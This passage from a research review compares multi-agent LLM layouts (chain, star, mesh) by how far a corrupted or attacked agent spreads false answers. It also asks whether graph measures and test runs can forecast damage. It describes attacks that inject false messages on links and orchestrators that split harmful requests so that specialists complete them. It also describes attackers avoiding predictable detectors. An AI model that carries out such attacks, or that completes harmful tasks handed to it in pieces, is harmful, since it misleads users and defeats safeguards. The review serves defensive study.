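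A team can also change its decision without adopting the injected bias. Some of the Qwen and Gemma models moved toward the injected answer, some became less stable without favoring it, and others moved away from it. A team that moved away from the injected answer could show a lot of change but little of the harm that an attacker wanted.

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used one-way links but found the chain safest. Their teams of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. They started with a fully connected team and removed links at random until only a chain was left.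 Their measure of error spread was highest in the fully connected team and up to 19% lower in the chain.

This measure averages over the positions of the corrupted agent, so a favorable position cannot explain the result. It also multiplies each agent's effect by 1/√d, where d is the agent's number of links. This weighting favors the fully connected team, where each of the six agents has five links and a weight of 0.45, compared with an average weight of 0.80 in the chain. If the 19% is a relative reduction and all positions in a team are equally harmful, a corrupted agent in the chain overturned the final answer less than half as often as one in the fully connected team.

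The two studies probably disagree because "fully connected" means something different in each. Shen and colleagues allow no loops, so their agents answer in a fixed order and each receives answers only from those before it. If the first agent is corrupted, the second receives only the false answer, and the third receives it from the first and perhaps again from the second. These agents have no round of independent answers to compare it with, whereas in Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected team, all the agents answer before seeing each other's answers.

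Having few links also makes it harder for a correct answer to spread. Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. This changed the final result least often in the chain, and the rate was 10.5% higher in the fully connected team. Without interference, teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, but the designer has to know which agents are accurate. Two existing methods that prune links automatically did no better than random graphs of moderate density.

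Chains may be better at passing on a specific instruction. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 900 tasks from software and data engineering. In one part of the benchmark, they placed an identifier in an early message and checked how far the agents passed it on word for word. Such details survived better in chains than in layouts where several branches meet at one agent, because that agent often dropped what only one branch had mentioned. For example, an agent acting as a deployment engineer might receive a verified software image from one colleague and a different image from another, then write a valid configuration that leaves out the verified one.

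The layout explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in how far the identifiers traveled. None of the agents was corrupted in this test, but the result suggests that adding sources to protect a team from false claims can also suppress a correct warning from one agent. Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular layout instead of running the same task in all of them, so the layouts are not perfectly comparable.

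### How tasks and models change the ranking

The effect of the task is clearest in Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, who kept the roles and memory fixed and changed the links. Their threat was a user who asks for something harmful, and all the agents were sound. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o teams with four specialists completed:

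| Environment | Harmful tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 100 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Writing code | 160 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Desktop computer | 44 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The star was the most dangerous layout in the browser and the least dangerous team layout for the other two kinds of task. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a layout's danger depends on which agents can see the user's goal. In the browser, the star's orchestrator gave each specialist a small step, such as clicking or filling in a field, that looked harmless on its own. Agents in the mesh saw the whole task and could refuse it. In coding tasks, the chain ran from design through coding and review to testing, so a harmful request reached the coder as an ordinary specification. The chain refused 8.1% of these requests at the planning stage, compared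 with 84.4% for a single agent.

The desktop results are weak evidence because the differences are small. The star completed four harmful tasks, the mesh six and the chain seven. The other two environments show large differences, but they also involved different tools, so the type of task was not the only thing that changed.

The mesh was safer in the browser but completed only 81% of ordinary tasks, while the other two layouts completed at least 95%. Layout mattered less with newer models. In every arrangement of roles that Hagag and colleagues tried, GPT-5.4 teams completed none of the harmful coding tasks and at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks.

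The results apply only indirectly to corrupted agents. A team that receives a harmful request is safe if any agent with enough authority refuses it, and that agent does not need a second opinion about the facts to refuse. A team with a corrupted member may instead need to notice that a plausible answer is wrong. Seeing the whole task should help in both cases.

The ranking of layouts can also change with the model when one agent is corrupted. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) ran 50 trials per configuration with three small open-weight models. The worst layout, or the tie for worst, was different for each model.

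### Larger groups

An early study of larger groups, *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), found a third ranking. It simulated 20 agents running on Llama 3 8B, each with its own memory. One agent spread false information through conversations between pairs of neighbors over 150 rounds. At its peak, an existing attack method misled agents on about 69% of questions in the fully connected group and about 20% in both the line and the star.

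In Men and colleagues' study, the line did well, as in *NetSafe*, but the fully connected group was clearly the worst. Men and colleagues explain that the message lost its force as agents retold it, so it did little harm far from its source. In a fully connected group, the attacker can speak to everyone directly, so the message needs no retelling. The *NetSafe* attacker could also reach everyone directly in a fully connected team, but each sound agent read answers from four sound teammates in the same round, whereas agents in Men and colleagues' study heard from one teammate at a time.

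In Passaro and colleagues' naming game with 10,000 simulated agents, connecting everyone usually had the opposite effect. Fully connected populations settled on a shared word faster than sparser ones, and in most settings it took a larger committed minority to make them switch. The measure is again different. It is the number of attackers needed to overturn an established convention, and a false claim can mislead many agents without overturning one. Passaro and colleagues warn that testing agents in a fully connected network may overstate how well they would hold up in a sparser one.

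## Can damage be forecast from the wiring before the team runs?

The wiring allows only a rough forecast of damage. When all the agents do the same job, measures computed from the graph usually rank positions correctly by how much damage a corrupted agent would do there, with a hub above a leaf, but they give little indication of how large the damage will be. When agents hold different information, the graph alone doesn't reliably show which links matter, and useful forecasts require some test runs of the team.

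### Graph measures on a team of five

In *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues tried the three measures introduced earlier: network efficiency, eigenvector centrality and the attacker's path share. Eigenvector centrality gives each agent a score proportional to the sum of its neighbors' scores. Path share is the share of shortest paths, counted in both directions, that start at the attacker or pass through it.

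All three are easy to compute for a plain star with one hub and four leaves. Let h be the hub's centrality, l a leaf's centrality and λ the constant of proportionality. The hub's neighbors are the four leaves, and each leaf's only neighbor is the hub:

λh = 4l and λl = h

Together these give λ = 2 and h = 2l. By convention, the squares of all the scores add up to 1, so h² + 4l² = 1. The hub's score is therefore 0.71 and each leaf's score is 0.35.

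Of the 20 shortest paths, four start at the hub and 12 run through it from one leaf to another, so the hub's path share is 16/20. A given leaf is a sender or relay only on the four paths that start there, so its share is 4/20. Efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the number of steps between them. Four pairs are one step apart and six are two steps apart, so efficiency is (4 + 6 × ½)/10 = 0.70.

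| Measure | Hub corrupted | Leaf corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Network efficiency | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Path share | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Degree + betweenness + closeness | 3.00 | 0.82 |

Efficiency is measured for the whole team, so it has the same value whichever agent is corrupted and cannot identify a dangerous position. The other measures rank the hub first, but it is twice as important as a leaf by some and four times as important by others. Corrupting the hub also did more damage than corrupting a leaf in the debates that Abedini and colleagues ran, but how much more depended heavily on the language model, which measures computed from the graph alone cannot take into account.

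The last row is a score that *MAS-Shield* (2025) uses to choose which agents to audit in each round. It adds the share of colleagues an agent is linked to (degree), the share of shortest paths between other agents that run through it (betweenness), and the inverse of its average distance from the others (closeness). The score works for the star but can mislead in a pipeline. In a chain of five with links counted in both directions, the middle agent scores 1.83 and the last agent 0.65. If the last agent delivers the result, it can make every answer wrong, yet an audit guided by this score would be least likely to check it.

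### NetSafe's correlations, recalculated

To test their measures, Yu and colleagues ranked their five layouts by each measure and compared that ranking with a ranking by the uncorrupted agents' accuracy after the last round. They used Kendall's tau, which here is the number of pairs of layouts that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by all ten pairs.

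The following table compares their correlations with a recalculation from their published tables.

| Measure | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, published and recalculated | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.07 |
| Centrality, published and recalculated | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.57 |
| Path share, published | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.37 |
| Path share, recalculated | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.50 |

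A good measure of danger should correlate negatively with accuracy, because high accuracy means little damage. Yu and colleagues instead prefer the path share because its average correlation is positive, and they set centrality aside because its average is negative. The −0.9 for centrality means that in nine of the ten pairs, the layout with the more central attacker ended with the lower accuracy. The tenth pair, the cycle and the fully connected team, is a tie. Centrality was therefore the best predictor of the three on the facts and common-sense tasks.

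The published path-share figures appear to have the wrong sign, since they would mean that a team is safer when more of its paths involve the attacker. Reversing the sign gives exactly the recalculated values for facts and mathematics, but for common sense the published and recalculated values also differ in size.

The 2024 preprint contains a related contradiction. Its abstract describes networks as safer when agents are farther from the attacker on average, but its list of safe traits includes a shorter average distance, with the path share as support. The example that follows supports the abstract, because the sixth agent was less accurate when it was next to the attacker. The published version drops the distance trait but keeps the correlations.

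The recalculation makes graph measures look more promising than Yu and colleagues concluded, but it rests on only five layouts. If the layouts' ranking by accuracy were random, centrality would match it this well, in the expected direction, once in 60 tries. With nine correlations, at least one such match is more likely to occur by chance. The two strong results are also not independent, because they come from the same five layouts with the attacker in the same places. Measuring damage by the drop in performance instead of final accuracy gives similar results, with correlations between centrality and damage of about 0.9 for facts, 0.7 for common sense and 0.2 for mathematics. Every layout lost about the same amount on mathematics, so there was almost no variation for centrality to predict.

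Centrality also did poorly when only the attacker's position changed, because a more central place in the chain did no extra damage.

The measure is also weak when every agent in a team has the same number of links. All agents then have the same centrality, so it cannot distinguish a cycle from a fully connected team of the same size. With one attacker, the two teams' performance on facts fell by similar amounts, but with two attackers, the fully connected team's performance fell far more than the cycle's.

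### Forecasts for a whole layout

A designer may want to compare layouts before deciding who does what. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested a way of doing this with three measures from linear algebra. They start from a matrix P that records how much weight each agent gives to each neighbor, and add up influence over paths of every length:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

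With γ = 0.9, each extra step reduces the weight by a tenth. The condition number of M is the ratio of the most to the least that M can stretch an input, so a high value suggests that a small disturbance could have a large effect. The spectral radius, the size of M's largest eigenvalue, should indicate whether errors build up. The spectral gap relates to how fast agents reach agreement.

The researchers ran three layouts 100 times each with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agents had to update a record correctly over 12 steps. To test sensitivity, they changed a number in the input by 15 and measured how much the final value changed.

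| Layout | Condition number | Change in final value | Spectral radius | Accumulated error without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10.0 | 238 | 1 | 2,094 |
| Mesh | 13.0 | 247 | 10 | 1,241 |
| Star | 28.6 | 444 | 10 | 1,184 |

The condition number ranked the three layouts correctly, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. The difference between the chain and the mesh is about a third of its standard error, so the experiment supports only the conclusion that the star was more sensitive than the other two.

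The spectral radius was a poor predictor of damage, since the chain had the lowest value but accumulated the most error. Parks and Alharthi explain that the radius describes how an existing error grows, while their agents kept adding new ones. The star and mesh also combined four answers at each step, which should halve random errors (1/√4). With this effect added, their formula predicts that the chain should accumulate twice as much error as the others. The observed ratios were 1.7 and 1.8. Averaging would not help in the same way against a mistake that all four agents share.

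Like efficiency, these measures give one value for a whole team, so they cannot show which agent would do the most damage if corrupted. The experiment changed an input and did not corrupt any agent.

### Measuring how each agent responds

A graph shows where an error could go but not how likely each agent is to repeat it. The 2026 study of error propagation by Yu, Lu and colleagues measures that likelihood. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), runs a team twice on the same question, with and without a planted error. An observer language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

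REPA uses these scores to estimate how changes in earlier messages affect each agent's input, and how much of a change in that input appears in the agent's output. It then multiplies these effects along each path from the planted error to the final answer and adds the results for all the paths.

A simplified version with one kind of error shows how this works. Suppose two coders and a merger all read the same brief. Each coder passes on 50% of an error in its input, and the merger passes on 90%. The merger's input depends 40% on each coder and 20% on the brief itself. The effect on the final program is then:

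- error in one coder's copy of the brief: 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.18
- error in the merger's copy: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- error in everyone's copy: 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.54

Yu, Lu and colleagues tested REPA on new questions with three Qwen models and six workflows. They compared predicted and measured effects using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. REPA scored 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the model. The best of three simpler methods, a regression from the planted error directly to the final change, scored 0.36 to 0.58.

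The comparison probably overstates the value of tracing errors from agent to agent. The regression used the same coefficients wherever the error entered, while REPA's input included whether one agent or all of them had received it. Errors that reached every agent did far more damage, so this information alone could account for much of REPA's lead. A regression fitted separately for each entry point would be a fairer baseline. The observer that scored the effects REPA had to predict also received details of the planted error, with instructions to ignore them.

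REPA was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly below the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten sets of questions, the correlation averaged 0.81 and the error averaged 0.29. For questions about photosynthesis, REPA ranked the effects well (a correlation of 0.82), but its estimates of their size were off by 0.39 on average.

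REPA also does not forecast from the wiring alone. The researchers fit it to one model and one workflow at a time, using about 100 measurements per agent, so a designer who changed the layout would have to measure again. It predicts the change in the final text, which differs from the chance that the answer is wrong.

### An agent that briefs everyone

The most useful result in the same study is that teams lost 16 to 27 points when every agent's input contained a factual error, but about 2 to 4 when a single agent's input did. Even the largest model, which had 122 billion parameters and the highest accuracy without errors, lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow, when every agent received the error.

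A corrupted orchestrator that writes the only brief its team sees is closer to the shared-error case than the single-error case, because its false statement reaches every worker at once and none of them has a correct version to compare it with. If the workers also see the user's original request, the loss could be closer to the lower range. The comparison is indirect, as it is for the product manager's specification, and an orchestrator may also have other powers, such as writing the final answer.

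The layout still mattered when every agent received the same error. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy in the mesh fell from 38% to 8%, but in a workflow with a feedback loop it fell only from 34% to 28%.

A diagram of links between agents can fail to show this risk. If five agents read the same specification from a shared folder, the diagram omits the folder, and it also omits the agent that last edited the specification unless that agent sends messages. A designer who wants to use graph measures should therefore draw the specification as a node with an arrow to every agent that reads it.

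### Ranking links instead of agents

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding which links to guard first. The method ranks links by the harm each would do if it carried false content, and it uses no data from attacks.

Six of MESA's eight features come from the graph. Three raise a link's score if many shortest paths use it or if there is no short way around it. The other three lower the score if the agents at its ends have many links, since a well-connected receiver has more to check a message against. The last two features come from running the team on ordinary tasks. One measures how much accuracy the team loses when the researchers remove the link, and the other how much it loses when they keep the link but replace its messages with empty filler. MESA converts each feature to a rank and averages the ranks.

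The main test used a customer service team that approves or denies requests such as refunds. The team has a customer-facing agent, a database agent, a policy agent, a transaction agent and a supervisor, each with access only to the records its job requires. Li and colleagues replaced the messages on one link at a time with plausible false ones and counted the cases that went from right to wrong. They ran 20 cases with three small models in five layouts.

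The worst fifth of the links accounted for 59% of successful attacks. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that entered through the links each method ranked highest.

| Ranking method | Top 10% of links | Top 20% of links |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5 | 22.0 |
| Graph features only | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| MESA (graph and test runs) | 33.9 | 42.9 |

In a ranking based on the attack results themselves, the top 10% of links would have covered 39.6%. The graph features alone closed only 6% of the gap between random choice and this ideal, while the full method closed 76%. These teams have 4 to 14 links, so "10%" means one or two links and "20%" means one to three.

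Much of the weakness of the graph features comes from symmetry. Every link in a one-way ring has the same graph score, as do the four links into the hub of a star. Suppose the supervisor is the hub, and only the database agent knows when the customer bought the product. Hiding the database agent's message would leave the supervisor unable to apply a 30-day limit, while hiding a greeting from the customer-facing agent would change nothing. No measure of the graph can detect this difference, though test runs can reveal it.

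The graph features may add nothing once the test runs are available. When Li and colleagues fitted the weights to attack data, the two test-run features alone scored 0.641 on a summary of coverage across all budgets, compared with 0.630 for all eight features together.

### What guarding the top links achieved

Li and colleagues then tested a detector on selected links, using two models and the same five layouts. The detector checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports a message and replaces suspicious messages with a neutral placeholder.

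| Links guarded | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding a fifth of the links was nearly as effective as guarding all of them and needed less than a quarter as many detector calls. The size of MESA's advantage over a random choice of links is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 21% to 44% for MESA's choice and from 0% to 29% for the random choice. Even with a detector on every link, about two-thirds of the attacks succeeded, so better placement cannot make up for a weak detector.

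Attackers can also avoid a defense they can predict. In three sparse layouts, the defender guarded two links and the attacker corrupted three. Attackers that chose MESA's top links succeeded in 9% of cases, but attackers that knew which links were guarded chose others and succeeded in 58%. Picking the two guarded links at random from the top four lowered the informed attackers' success rate to 48% but raised the other attackers' rate to 13%.

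MESA's scores apply to links, and adding them up does not measure the danger of an agent. A sender with many outgoing links gets a lower score for each one because a false message on a single link reaches only one reader, but if the sender is corrupted, all its links can carry the false message. The same caution applies to receivers. *Sherlock* found that faults did more damage in steps that combine many inputs, but those faults were in the step's own work, not in one of the messages it received.

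### How much role and task add

Information about how the agents used their links doubled the coverage of a graph-based ranking in the customer service team but added almost nothing in the software team. All five software agents received the full task, so each could check a false message against it, and MESA covered only 1.2 points more of the successful attacks than random choice. MESA's ranking was also nearly useless in two random networks with many alternative routes.

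The success rate of attacks also depended on the type of task. A false message on a single link succeeded up to 35% of the time in customer service, depending on the layout, but at most about 7% of the time in debates where all agents had the same question. Anyone forecasting damage should therefore first check whether any agent holds information that the others cannot verify.

An agent's role can affect how readily other agents believe it. False content from the database agent did more damage than false content from the customer-facing agent, which Li and colleagues attribute to the other agents treating database reports as fact. A link's closeness to the deciding agent was a less helpful feature. Adding it lowered the coverage of the top 20% by 4.4 points, so a designer cannot assume that the links nearest the supervisor are always the ones to guard.

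Position is a better guide to damage when agents are interchangeable, as they were in the naming game that Passaro and colleagues simulated. In that game, ranking whole networks was harder than ranking positions. When attackers were placed at random, the four network types followed the expected order in only five of eight combinations of model and direction of change, and followed the reverse order in one.

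Even in that simple game, the size of the effect depended far more on the model and the convention than on the wiring. In the very uneven network, the median share of random attackers needed to overturn a convention ranged from 0.1% to 37% across models and directions. For any one model and direction, changing the network altered that median by at most a factor of about three.

In small working teams, the difference is less extreme. Mazumder and colleagues found that layout had about as large an effect as the choice of model on the tasks in *AgentCollabBench*. In *ResMAS*, Zhou and colleagues also made a team more resilient to random errors by rewriting its agents' prompts once, without changing the links between agents. A forecast based only on the wiring would have missed this improvement.
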